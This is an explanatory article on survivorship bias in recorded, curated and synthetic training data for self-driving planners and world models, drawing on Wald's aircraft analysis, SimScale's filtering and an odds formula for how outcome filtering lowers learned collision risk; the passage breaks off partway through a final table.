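# Survivorship bias in synthetic and curated training data for self-driving systems

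## What survivorship bias means in driving data

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some selection while overlooking those that did not. In self-driving research, the term describes a weakness of training data. Recordings of traffic contain very few collisions, and the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely, so software trained on these recordings can rate dangerous actions as safer than they are.

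A recording might show a car overtaking on the left, swinging into the lane ten metres ahead of the recording vehicle, and slowing down. Researchers call the recording vehicle the ego vehicle, and use the same term for a vehicle under a computer's control. The ego vehicle is closing the gap at five metres per second, so the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both cars keep their speed and direction, is two seconds. The driver brakes, the gap opens again, and the log ends with both cars undamaged. The log is accurate, but a program that learns from thousands of such logs gets only close cut-ins that end safely, and no examples of the same cut-in with a driver who braked late or not at all.

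A safe ending depends on the driver at least as much as on the situation. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) built 1,000 versions of a cut-in in a driving simulator by varying its distance, speed and angle and the starting gap between the cars. A learned driving program crashed in 565 of them. They designed the versions as a stress test, so this is not a crash rate for real roads, but it shows how badly a cut-in can go with a different driver.

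### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, studied the probability that a hit would bring down an aircraft, but he had hit counts only for the aircraft that came back. In the popular version, he tells the generals to put armour where the returning planes have no holes. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this scene. However, he quotes a colleague of Wald's who recalled that the military wanted to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out why those counts were misleading.

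*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of Wald's wartime memoranda, includes an example with 400 aircraft. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 60 return with one to five hits each, and 20 do not return. The 60 damaged aircraft carry 102 hits in total, none of which brought an aircraft down, so data from the returning aircraft alone would suggest that hits are harmless.

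Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit was as dangerous as the one before. He then looked for the probability *q* of surviving a single hit that would fit both the hit counts and the 20 losses:

0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

Each term on the left takes the share of aircraft that returned with a given number of hits and scales it up to the share that would have returned with that many if the bullets had been dummies. The terms must add up to 0.20, the share of aircraft that were hit. The solution is *q* = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane. Wald could estimate this chance, instead of concluding that hits were harmless, because he knew how many planes had taken off. The equivalent number in driving is a count of all dangerous encounters, including those whose records are gone, and someone who downloads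 a dataset may have no way to get it.

### Planners, world models and their data

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed. Engineers can build one with imitation learning, which trains it to copy demonstrations of good driving, either recorded from people or computed by another program. After training on enough cut-ins like the one above, the planner brakes because the drivers braked. It has not learned what braking prevented, which may not matter until it meets a situation unlike any in the demonstrations.

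Other systems compare several candidate actions before choosing one. To do this, they need a risk estimate for each action, which is the probability of harm the system assigns to it in a given situation, sometimes weighted by severity. A risk estimate is well calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions rated at a 1% risk end in harm.

A world model can supply such estimates. It is a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, often as video, from the current view and a candidate action. The system can run it once for "brake" and once for "hold speed" and compare the two predicted futures. If the model generates a safe ending for both, the comparison can't show which action is safer. Testers therefore want high collision recall, which is the share of actual collisions that the model predicts. They must also check the false collision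 rate, the share of safely ended cases for which it predicts a collision, because a model that always predicted a collision would have perfect recall.

Recorded training data come from the sensors of vehicles on real roads. Synthetic data come from a simulator or a generative model, where a program can try dangerous actions without hurting anyone. Either kind becomes curated data once a person or a program chooses which parts to keep. Curation can increase the share of dangerous scenarios in a dataset. For example, *Watch out for the risky actors* (2021) proposed using a numerical measure of risk to search public datasets for difficult scenarios.

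Such a search mostly turns up near misses, which are conflicts between road users that came close to a collision but ended without one, like the cut-in above. Near misses are more frequent than crashes, and researchers commonly identify them in recorded paths using surrogate safety measures, as *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) explains. Time to collision is one such measure. Official crash reports mostly leave out near misses because most regulations require a report only after injury or property damage, according to *SAVeD* (2025), which presents a dataset of crash and near-miss videos. Near misses are good evidence of how danger builds up, but they all ended without a collision, so a dataset can contain many of them and still have survivorship bias.

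Fixed recordings also cause a problem in testing. Suppose the planner under test decides to hold its speed at the cut-in. The recording still shows the ego vehicle slowing down, as the human driver made it do, so the collision that the planner would have caused never appears. Jha and colleagues give this lack of a control-feedback loop as one reason to use a simulator. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next, so the test can show the results of its mistakes.

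### Three causes under one name

A dataset can lack collisions for quite different reasons, and the phrase "survivorship bias" tends to get attached to all of them.

Collisions are rare in driving data partly because they are rare on the road. Suppose a company records a million miles of ordinary driving and keeps every second of it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human rate at about one fatality in 100 million miles, so the company should expect about 0.01 fatal crashes, and its log will almost certainly contain none. The log describes those miles correctly, but it is too short to distinguish a safe driver from one who is ten times as dangerous.

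Driving data can also lack examples of certain actions. Suppose a company collects 10,000 close cut-ins, and a careful driver brakes promptly in every one. The data give a good estimate of how a close cut-in ends when the driver brakes promptly, but they include no cases where the driver holds speed. Any estimate for those cases has to come from somewhere else, perhaps physics, a simulator or the model's extrapolation. Safety operators in test vehicles add to the problem because they take over before the software's action has played out.

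In outcome filtering, a person or procedure removes records because of how they ended. Suppose that in another set of cut-ins some drivers braked late, and 50 of the encounters ended in a collision. An engineer preparing demonstrations for imitation learning deletes 45 of the 50 and keeps all the safe ones. This is sensible, because the planner should not learn to copy crashes. But the retention rate, the share of events of one kind that remains after collection and filtering, is now 10% for collisions and 100% for safe endings. Anyone who later uses the same files to estimate the risk of late braking will greatly underestimate it.

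Only outcome filtering is survivorship bias in the strict sense. As with Wald's aircraft, the harmful events took place and their records are missing because of the harm. Rarity is not a selection effect. Missing actions do involve selection, but drivers choose their actions before any outcome occurs. A complete log of careful driving is accurate about careful drivers and contains nothing about other actions. Reading it as evidence that "close cut-ins are safe" is a mistake, because it only shows what happens when careful drivers respond to them.

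Collecting more miles of the same kind will gradually fix rarity, but it won't add missing actions if the same careful drivers are driving, or correct outcome filtering if the same filter is applied. A real dataset can have all three problems at once, and you can't tell which ones it has from the number of collisions, which may well be zero.

### The curse of rarity

Even on its own, rarity is a bigger problem than just having too few examples. Liu and Feng argue that the root difficulty in making self-driving vehicles safe is the combination of rare events with a huge variety of possible situations.

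Variety is an old problem, which the mathematician Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Mapping a function of *d* variables to within an error *ε* on a grid takes on the order of (1/*ε*)^*d* evaluations. The simulated cut-in had four variables, so ten settings of each would give 10,000 versions. A real cut-in also depends on the weather, the light, the road layout and everyone else nearby. Ten more variables with ten settings each would bring the count to 100 trillion, and a few hundred recorded collisions would leave nearly all of those combinations unsampled.

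The rarity of critical events also interferes with training. A neural network learns through small corrections to its parameters. Each example yields a correction (the gradient), and the training program averages these corrections over many examples. Liu and Feng split the examples into normal events and rare critical ones, and suppose that the corrections from normal events average out to zero as far as safety is concerned. Individually they are not zero, so they add noise. Setting them all to zero would leave the expected value of the average unchanged and cut its variance by a factor of at least 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of critical events in the data. If *ρ* is one in a million, as in Liu and Feng's example, ordinary training needs at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision.

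The factor of a million depends on the assumption that corrections from normal and critical events have the same average squared size. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's parameters are still random. It looks harder to defend later, because a network that already handles ordinary traffic should get only small corrections from it, and small corrections add little noise. Without the assumption, Liu and Feng's theorem establishes only that leaving out normal events does not increase the variance. The million therefore illustrates how large the effect can be, and the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

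Rarity also makes safety hard to measure, for a simpler reason. The relative uncertainty of a count of *k* independent events is about 1/√*k*, so estimating a fatality rate to within 10% takes about 100 fatalities, or ten billion miles at the human rate. Liu and Feng cite requirements of hundreds of millions, and sometimes hundreds of billions, of miles to validate a self-driving vehicle against human drivers. More ordinary driving improves the estimate, but only as fast as dangerous events occur in it.

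Liu and Feng warn that training on crashes alone may not work, because training also requires near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash. Without both, there is no way to tell which actions made the difference. They add that much of a crash recording may be uninformative too, since the danger often begins only when another road user does something unexpected.

### How the idea entered the driving literature

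Researchers described this bias before it was called survivorship bias. In 2022, Jha and colleagues described real-world driving datasets as biased towards safer scenes, after measuring how much other road users restricted the ego vehicle's safe options in one public dataset, Argoverse. They attributed the bias to the people who drive or monitor the recording vehicles, who tend to avoid danger. In the terms used above, their explanation is mostly about missing actions. Liu and Feng, writing the same year, focused on rarity and said little about drivers' choices.

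World models made the problem more pressing because they are meant to predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier driving world models, trained only on expert driving, produce "consistently safe yet inaccurate" futures. They explained that human drivers stay within a narrow range of behaviour, so a model has little data from which to predict the result of an action such as swerving off the road. To fill this gap, they added simulated bad driving to the training data.

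The name "survivorship bias" in driving data comes from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison preprint dated November 2026. It defines the bias as a world model learning what follows a dangerous situation only from encounters that ended well. Its main evidence is that two existing models usually generated a safe future even from footage taken half a second before a real crash. According to the preprint, the bias arises because dangerous events are rare, staging them on a large scale is unacceptably risky, and drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts in time.

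Those causes amount to rarity and missing actions. They do not include outcome filtering, so the parallel with Wald is looser than the name "survivorship bias" suggests. Wald's correction started from a count of what was missing, which was 20 lost aircraft. An engineer can in principle count deleted crash records, but not the crashes that careful drivers prevented, because those never happened. The name still reasonably describes the effect on a world model, which can be much the same whether crash records were deleted or never existed.

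## How harmful outcomes drop out of recorded, curated and synthetic data

A close cut-in reaches a training set as a collision only if the driver fails to prevent the crash, the car's recorder saves the right seconds, and the company that owns the recording gives it to whoever is building the dataset. The dataset's editors then have to select the recording, and it has to pass their automatic quality checks. An event can drop out at any of these stages, and only some of the losses are outcome filtering.

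### On the road

Most of the harmful outcomes missing from driving data are probably missing because drivers prevented the crash, so there was none to record. Cautious drivers also leave longer gaps, which prevents some near misses.

In a test vehicle, a safety operator takes over when the software seems about to make a mistake. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing teams record these interventions along with the operator's feedback, such as a note about an uncomfortable swerve. The dangerous situation stays in the data, but the recorded outcome is the one that followed the operator's intervention. Without it, the software might have braked half a second later, or it might have hit another car. To find out, an engineer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software keep driving.

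### How much danger is left in Argoverse

Jha and colleagues put a number on the danger that remains in a public dataset of human-controlled or human-monitored driving. Their measure, the safety threat indicator, is the share of the ego vehicle's safe paths that other road users take away. A program counts the safe paths over a short period twice, once with everybody on the road (*N*) and once on an empty road (*N*₀). The score of the whole scene is

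(*N*₀ − *N*) / *N*₀

A score of 0 means that the other road users block none of the ego vehicle's safe paths, and a score of 1 means that they block all of them. To score a single road user, the program removes only that one, counts the safe paths again, and divides the number gained by *N*₀.

Suppose the ego vehicle would have 40 safe paths on an empty road. A car cuts in from the left while a truck drives alongside on the right, leaving 4 safe paths, so the scene's score is 36/40 = 0.9. Without the car there would be 28 safe paths, 24 more than with both vehicles present, so the car's score is 24/40 = 0.6. Without the truck there would be 10, or 6 more, so the truck's score is 6/40 = 0.15. The two scores add up to less than 0.9 because the car and the truck block some of the same paths.

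The number of possible paths is infinite, so Jha and colleagues divide the road around the ego vehicle into a grid and count the cells it can safely reach within a time limit. For recorded scenes, they can use the positions that other road users later occupied instead of predicting those users' movements.

In Argoverse, 0.257% of road users and 4.75% of driving scenarios score 0.9 or more. At least 90% of road users score 0, meaning that removing any one of them would not open up any extra cells. Scenarios score higher because several cars can together block most of the road even if no single car does. Still, at least half of the scenarios score 0, and the 90th percentile is 0.454.

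Jha and colleagues scored every scene at each time step, so the 4.75% is a share of time steps, not of separate encounters. They describe Argoverse as having a little over 50 scenes, so a few long stretches of dense traffic could account for many of the high scores. The indicator also measures how many options a car has lost, which is not quite the same as danger. A car boxed in by a slow queue can reach hardly any cells but is unlikely to come to much harm. In the simulated cut-ins, though, the score was higher in the runs that ended in an accident, and the probability of an accident within the next three seconds rose with the score.

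The figures support the claim that threatening moments are a small part of Argoverse. They are not evidence that anyone removed records, because a complete log of careful driving would produce the same distribution.

### What the recorder saves

Cars with many sensors produce more data than a company can easily store or search, so engineers decide in advance what the fleet should send back. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, engineers can preset vehicles to record a particular scenario, such as a vehicle overtaking in a tunnel, change the settings remotely, and wait for the scenario to occur. Engineers also collect data from the moments when a driver switches the system off.

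Triggered recording can lose dangerous events or gather more of them, depending on the trigger. Suppose a company saves the 20 seconds around every episode of hard braking. It will collect many close cut-ins in which the driver reacted late, but it will miss one in which the driver was looking at a phone, never braked, and avoided a crash only because the other car happened to speed up. That clip would have been rare evidence of what can follow a cut-in when nobody brakes. An actual impact would probably set off the trigger too, so this recorder would keep collisions but lose some unusual driver behavior, such as failing to brake.

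Official crash records contain too little information to train self-driving systems. European rules now require event data recorders in cars with higher levels of automation, but these devices don't capture details of a crash's location, path, time or surroundings. In the United States, companies report crashes in text documents. Sandhaus and colleagues reproduce a California form with fields such as the date, the vehicles involved and a description of the damage. Safety researchers can use these records to count crashes, but developers can't use them to train a world model that learns from video.

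### Why companies keep crash records to themselves

Companies hold richer recordings but release few of them. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023, each from a different organisation working on self-driving vehicles. Most were engineers or researchers at carmakers and specialised technology firms.

The interviewees worried mainly that sharing crash data would show competitors how a company builds its system. A competitor with the files could work out which events the company counts as dangerous, how it prepares data for its models, and where its vehicles fail. One interviewee described going through the images a model had got wrong, adding similar images to the training set, and repeating the process until the failure went away, which makes the collection more or less a list of the system's weaknesses. The interviewees didn't regard privacy as the real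 obstacle. Their companies already blur faces, and some use stronger protections, so Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be partly an excuse. The cost of storing and moving the files also seemed manageable.

Another interviewee raised liability, pointing out that many rare events involve drivers doing something illegal. If those recordings became public, customers might stop letting the company collect their data, and it would lose recordings of both safe and dangerous events.

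The recordings are also expensive to find. Raw data has no labels marking critical events, so staff have to define what they are looking for and then search for it. One interviewee's company had an annotation department of 600 to 700 people. After spending that much, companies treat the recordings they find as a competitive advantage, and even sharing them between departments can cause friction.

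Twelve interviews with people from the researchers' extended professional networks are enough to learn what reasons insiders give for withholding crash records, but not to estimate how many records exist or what share stays private. For anyone who relies on published data, withholding still works like outcome filtering, because crashes that took place are missing from the public data largely for being crashes.

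The company still has the file and can train on it. All the interviewees worked mainly with their own company's data, and none reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles. Public datasets consist mostly of everyday driving, according to reviews that Sandhaus and colleagues cite. A bias that academics measure in public data may therefore be weaker in a company's private data, but it may also be just as strong, and outsiders have no good way to check.

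### What the editors select

People who assemble a dataset can leave out collisions without meaning to. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes common requirements for large automotive datasets, such as minimum numbers of objects, traffic lights and signs to label, the distance to record in different countries, and the mix of weather, light and road types. A team could meet all of these without including a single collision, because none of them concerns how an encounter ends.

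Curators who look for hazards may still select scenes by what is on the road. CODA, a public dataset that Sandhaus and colleagues mention, collects unusual cases for training object detectors. This can help a car recognise a strange object in its lane, but training a detector doesn't require data on what would have happened if the driver had kept going.

Abbaspour and colleagues report second-hand that Waymo uses a model to flag poor behaviour in over 100 million miles of autonomous driving, then trains on those cases in a simulator. If this is right, developers don't always discard their failures, although poor behaviour includes much more than collisions.

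Imitation learning gives engineers a reason to favour good drivers when they select data. Suppose a manufacturer ranks the drivers in its fleet and trains only on clips from the top tenth. The selection method determines what data is lost. If the manufacturer ranks drivers by their history and keeps everything the top tenth record afterwards, including any crashes, the selection comes before the outcomes, and the dataset mainly lacks the actions that skilled drivers don't take. It might instead discard individual clips that end badly, which is outcome filtering. Skilled drivers seldom crash, so the two datasets could look almost identical, and someone with only the finished files would struggle to tell which method the manufacturer used.

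Checks for technical quality can unintentionally remove crash recordings. A hard impact can knock a camera out of alignment, blur the picture or cut the recording short. A filter that rejects misaligned, blurred or incomplete clips would then reject crashes more often than safe drives. Engineers can test for this by running known crash recordings through the filter and counting how many pass.

Collections of dashcam crashes have the opposite bias, because people save and upload clips in which something happened and leave out uneventful journeys. Sandhaus and colleagues list footage from ordinary cars among the sources that academic researchers use for near-crashes, since they rarely get records from test vehicles. If half the clips in such a collection end in a crash, that fraction reflects what people chose to upload, and a model that used it as the crash rate on the road would greatly overestimate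 the danger.

### SimScale's procedure

A simulator can produce a collision as easily as a safe drive, but collisions appear in synthetic data only if the engineers keep them. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to teach planners to recover from situations that human drivers seldom get into, such as drifting out of a lane or coming too close to another car. They started with a public collection of about 100,000 recorded scenarios and used the camera images to reconstruct the streets in three dimensions. Their method was Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They left out stretches where the reconstruction was poor.

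Their program, SimScale, then turns each recorded scenario into new ones:

1. **Perturb the ego path.** The program replaces the next four seconds of recorded driving with a different path from a library of 16,384 typical human paths. The new path has to stay fairly close to the recorded one, with limits of 20 metres lengthwise, 2 metres sideways and 20 degrees in heading.
2. **Simulate reactions.** The other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle's new path. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.
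3. **Score the perturbation.** The program drops the path if it leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes the rendering unstable. It also drops any path with a driving score below 0.8.
4. **Generate a pseudo-expert path.** A computed driver takes over from wherever the ego vehicle has ended up and drives for another four seconds. This path is the demonstration that a planner will later copy.
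5. **Simulate, score and filter again.** The other vehicles react to the demonstration, and the program scores it by a stricter standard. It keeps the scene only if the demonstration passes.

Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of pseudo-expert. One searches recorded human paths for one that leads back to where the human driver actually went. The other is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that has the exact position of everything in the simulation.

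The driving score runs from 0 to 1, although benchmarks report it out of 100. It multiplies four penalty terms by a weighted average. The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights, and a zero in any of them makes the score zero. The average covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. A perturbed path can lose a few points for discomfort and still reach 0.8. A demonstration must get full marks on everything except progress, where about half is enough.

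After up to five rounds of sampling, Tian and colleagues had 237,000 scenes with demonstrations by PDM-Closed and 147,000 with retrieved human paths, which passed the filter less often. By design, the filter kept no demonstrations with at-fault collisions.

Two rounds of sampling produced 120,000 valid scenes when the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle and 141,000 when they didn't. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer collisions in the non-reactive traffic. If they are right, the filter removed at least 21,000 reactive scenes because of collisions. The reactive scenes were better training material even though there were fewer of them.

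SimScale's output resembles the near misses in recorded data. The perturbation can bring the ego vehicle close to danger, and the pseudo-expert then steers it back to safety. Tian and colleagues ran a simple planner on these scenes and on ordinary driving, and confirmed that these scenes are harder. But because the program deletes any attempt in which the pseudo-expert fails, every remaining demonstration ends safely.

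### What SimScale's gains show

Tian and colleagues trained several planners with and without the simulated scenes and tested them on two benchmarks, navhard and navtest. Navhard has 244 difficult real scenarios and 4,164 synthetic ones derived from them. Navtest has 12,146 real scenarios covering a wide range of conditions. Two of the planners, LTF and DiffusionDrive, learn by imitation. Another, GTRS-Dense, scores many candidate paths and picks the best. In the runs shown here, its training on the simulated scenes used only scores.

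| Planner | What it learns from simulated scenes | navhard, without → with | navtest, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Demonstrations | 24.4 → 30.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | Demonstrations | 27.5 → 32.6 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | Scores | 38.3 → 46.9 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | Scores | 41.9 → 48.0 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

GTRS-Dense had the largest gain on navhard, 8.6 points, but it didn't imitate any of the simulated demonstrations in that run. The planners that did imitate them gained 5.8 and 5.1 points on navhard. A different planner from GTRS-Dense had the largest gain on navtest, 2.9 points.

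So a planner that learns by imitation can benefit from demonstrations with all the failures removed. Tian and colleagues report no run with the failures left in, so it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from removing them. The planners also received more data and more difficult scenes, and either could explain the gains. Leaving failures out is still a sensible choice for imitation learning, in SimScale or any other simulator where a program provides the expert driving.

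Removing failures is also not enough to make a demonstration useful. All the planners did better on navhard with demonstrations by PDM-Closed than with retrieved human paths. Tian and colleagues attribute this to PDM-Closed's more varied driving, whereas the retrieved paths always lead back to the human driver's route.

### Demonstrations and outcomes

A planner that learns by imitation needs examples of situations paired with good actions. A model that predicts outcomes also needs examples of bad actions, along with a record of what followed each action, good or bad. A filter that improves a dataset for imitation can therefore make it misleading for predicting outcomes.

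Suppose a pseudo-expert swerves right in 1,000 simulated scenes with a van in the next lane. It has enough room in 700 scenes and hits the van in the other 300. The filter keeps only the 700 successful swerves. A planner that imitates them may still learn something useful about when to swerve, because the van is far enough away in every example. But a model trained on them to predict outcomes has no examples of swerves into small gaps, so it would fit its training data perfectly if it predicted that every swerve succeeds.

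Deleting all 1,000 swerves would arguably do less damage. The model would have no evidence about swerving, and an engineer who counted the actions in the dataset could spot the gap. Filtering by outcome leaves 700 swerves with a false success rate of 100%, and an engineer who only counted actions would not notice the problem.

This loss is avoidable in a simulator. SimScale scores each scene before keeping or dropping it, so an engineer could save the failures in a separate file, marked as failures. This would require some extra rendering, because Tian and colleagues describe rendering the camera views only for valid paths.

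### Whether scoring planners still see bad paths

The argument so far treats each SimScale scene as having one action, the demonstration. But *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained GTRS-Dense to use camera images to score paths from a fixed library of 16,384. The library is the same for every scene, so in a typical scene many of its paths must leave the road or hit something. The planner needs to learn that these paths are bad to score them properly.

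*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a closely related planner that gets such labels from a program, which computes rule-based driving scores for the candidate paths. Parts of the network learn to predict those scores. If SimScale's training works the same way, GTRS-Dense was trained on low scores for many bad paths, even in scenes where the filter had ensured a good demonstration.

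Bad paths in the simulated scenes probably have labels too. Tian and colleagues write that the scoring planner learns to predict reward signals based on the driving score, but they don't say which paths get a label. But it is hard to see how a planner could learn to rank thousands of paths if only one path per scene had a score, and that score was always nearly perfect.

This would help explain why GTRS-Dense did not need the simulated demonstrations. With scores alone, the smaller version reached 46.9 on navhard, compared with 46.1 when it also imitated PDM-Closed. The larger version reached 48.0 and 47.7, respectively. These differences are small, and another table in the paper gives 45.9 instead of 46.9 for what appears to be the same run, which would reverse the order for the smaller version. The safer conclusion is that the simulated demonstrations added little once the planner had the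 scores. Human demonstrations in the real scenes still helped, since both versions did worse when Tian and colleagues trained them on real data alone without those demonstrations.

Labels for bad paths would correct only part of the selection. SimScale keeps a scene only if the pseudo-expert found a nearly perfect way out, so every scene in the set has at least one safe path. This filter removes scenes with no escape, and scenes where PDM-Closed failed to find one, so their paths would never be labeled. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed fails in extreme cases. A planner trained on the remaining scenes could learn to overrate its best option when all the options are bad.

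The labels also depend on what the other cars do. Tian and colleagues describe reactive simulation as resource-intensive and run it only on a reduced set of perturbations, so they probably didn't simulate reactions separately for each of the 16,384 paths in every scene. If they didn't, a label can be wrong wherever another driver would have braked or swerved in response. A label is also only a number, so a world model that predicts video can't learn from it what a collision looks like.

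### Generators that learn from safe logs

SimScale calculates where the vehicles go, so it can produce collisions, which a filter can then remove. A generative model trained on recorded traffic may produce almost none.

Engineers train such a model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded futures more likely under it. In the earlier example of 10,000 close cut-ins, a careful driver always brakes promptly and the gap opens again. If the model assigns a probability *c* to a collision in these situations, a common measure of its error on each recording is −log(1 − *c*), which is smallest when *c* = 0. Training therefore pushes the predicted probability of a collision towards zero, even if no records have been deleted.

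The model's prediction may be about right when the ego vehicle brakes promptly. It becomes unreliable when an engineer gives the model the same cut-in with an instruction to hold speed. The recordings include many cars holding their speed, mostly with nothing in the way, and many close cut-ins, always with braking. All of these end safely, so another safe ending fits the data best. The model might make the other car speed away, open the gap for no physical reason, or disregard the instruction and slow the ego vehicle down. The recordings contain no evidence against any of these futures, so a model can look accurate on ordinary test drives and still be wrong in this case.

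Generating more data doesn't fix this. An engineer could use the model to produce a million new cut-ins with different weather and cars, but they would contain no more information about what happens without braking than the original 10,000.

If the recordings include a few collisions, the generator may occasionally produce one. It will probably do so badly because it has had so few examples, and the cars may melt into each other or vanish on impact. Someone who then removes unrealistic videos to improve image quality will remove these collisions too.

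## How missing collisions lower an estimated risk

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which outcome filtering lowers a learned risk. Suppose drivers merge in front of a van 10,000 times in much the same situation, and 200 of the merges (2%) end in a collision while 9,800 end safely. If 5% of the collisions and 95% of the safe merges remain after collection and editing, the training set has 10 collisions and 9,310 safe merges. A model that fits it perfectly will estimate the risk at 10 in 9,320, or about 0.11%, instead of 2%.

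### The odds formula

Let *p* be the true probability of a collision for one action in one situation. Let *r*₁ be the retention rate of collisions and *r*₀ the retention rate of safe endings. Among the records that remain, the share of collisions is

*p*′ = *p r*₁ / (*p r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

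*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*₁/*r*₀

The learned odds are the true odds times the ratio of the two retention rates. For the merge, the true odds are 1 to 49 and the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the learned odds are 1 to 931.

The bias depends on the ratio of the share of collisions kept to the share of safe endings kept, not on either share alone. A company that randomly discards 95% of both has a ratio of 1, so its estimate is noisier but not biased. A dashcam collection can have a ratio far above 1. If people upload half of their crashes and one in 200 of their safe merges, the ratio is 100, and a 2% risk looks like 67%.

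The filter also distorts high risks. With a ratio of 1/19, a situation that actually ends in a collision 90% of the time does so in only 32% of the remaining records. Safe endings outnumber collisions in the data until the true risk passes 95%. A world model that generates the most likely future would therefore show a safe ending in many situations where a crash is very likely.

### From a wrong risk to a wrong choice

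Suppose a planner weighs risk against progress by assigning a cost of 1,000 units to a collision and 5 units to waiting for the next gap, and that waiting carries no risk. The true collision risk of merging is 0.02, so the expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units and the planner should wait. With the learned risk, the expected cost is only about 1.07 units, so the planner merges.

Merging is worthwhile when its risk is below 0.5%, since 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. With the filtered data, a learned risk of 0.5% corresponds to a true risk of 8.7%, so the planner merges whenever the true risk is below 8.7%. At that limit, merging carries an average penalty of 87 units. The bias changes the planner's choice only when the true risk is between 0.5% and 8.7%. At lower risks, merging is the right choice anyway, and at higher risks, the planner still waits.

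Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended training a classifier on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Under this approach, waiting can be right even when a merge would probably go well. But the probabilities must be correct for the road, and a classifier trained on data with collisions filtered out can underestimate the risk.

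Planners that use video predictions can make the same mistake without ever computing a probability. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the system generates a future for each candidate path and gives it a reward:

*R* = *S* × (*w*_T TTC + *w*_P *P* + *w*_C *C*) / (*w*_T + *w*_P + *w*_C)

*P* is progress, *C* is comfort, and TTC measures how long the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from other road users. Each *w* is a weight. *S* is a safety factor between 0 and 1 that drops if the video contains a collision, and drops further if the collision comes early.

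Suppose the three weights are equal. Merging scores 0.7 for TTC and 1 for both progress and comfort, which averages 0.9. Waiting scores 1 for TTC, 0.4 for progress and 1 for comfort, which averages 0.8. If the video of the merge shows a collision and *S* falls to 0.2, the reward for merging is 0.18 and the system waits. If it shows a safe ending, *S* stays at 1 and the system merges.

A video model that reproduced the frequencies in the filtered merge data would show a collision in about one run in 932, instead of the true one in 50. Even an unbiased model would show a safe ending in 98% of runs, so one video per action is a poor way to detect a 2% risk. The TTC term helps a little because it can lower the reward for a close pass that ends safely.

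### When the order of actions survives

If retention depends only on the outcome, the filter multiplies the odds of a collision by the same number for every action, so the order of the actions doesn't change. Pozzolo et al. found that undersampling, which removes part of the more common class before training, also preserved the ranking, but the probabilities were no longer calibrated.

The table below adds a second option, merging behind the van. The dataset keeps 5% of collisions and 95% of safe endings for every action.

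| Action | True risk | Learned risk | True expected cost | Learned expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Merge behind the van | 0.8% | 0.042% | 8 | 0.42 |
| Merge ahead of the van | 2% | 0.107% | 20 | 1.07 |

A planner that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk still waits. The error matters once the planner weighs risk against the delay from waiting, because both merges look safer than they are. A test that only checks whether a model rates dangerous actions as riskier than safe ones would miss this error.

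The order of the estimated risks can change if retention depends on the situation as well as the outcome. Suppose the ego vehicle can merge inside a tunnel or just after it. An image-quality filter rejects most crash footage from the tunnel, where the light is poor, but keeps half of the crash footage from outside. It keeps 95% of the footage of safe endings in both places.

| Action | True risk | Collisions kept | Learned risk |
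|---|---|---|---|
| Merge after the tunnel | 0.8% | 50% | 0.42% |
| Merge in the tunnel | 2% | 5% | 0.107% |

The more dangerous merge now looks about four times safer than the other one, because its true odds of a collision are only about 2.5 times as high, while its collisions are ten times less likely to stay in the dataset. If both merges took place in the tunnel, they would have the same retention rates, and the filtering would not change which one looked more dangerous. So this kind of filtering mostly misleads a planner whose options lead into different situations, or an engineer who searches a dataset for the most dangerous places.

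When the chance of keeping a collision in the dataset depends on its severity, the ranking of actions by estimated risk can reverse even within one scene, because some actions lead to harder impacts than others. Suppose a collision behind the van is always a minor bump, counted as 100 units of harm, and a collision ahead of it is always severe, counted as 2,000. The dataset keeps half of the bumps, 1% of the severe collisions and 95% of the safe endings.

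| Action | Cost of a collision | Risk, true → learned | Expected cost, true → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind the van | 100 | 1% → 0.53% | 1 → 0.53 |
| Merge ahead of the van | 2,000 | 2% → 0.021% | 40 → 0.43 |

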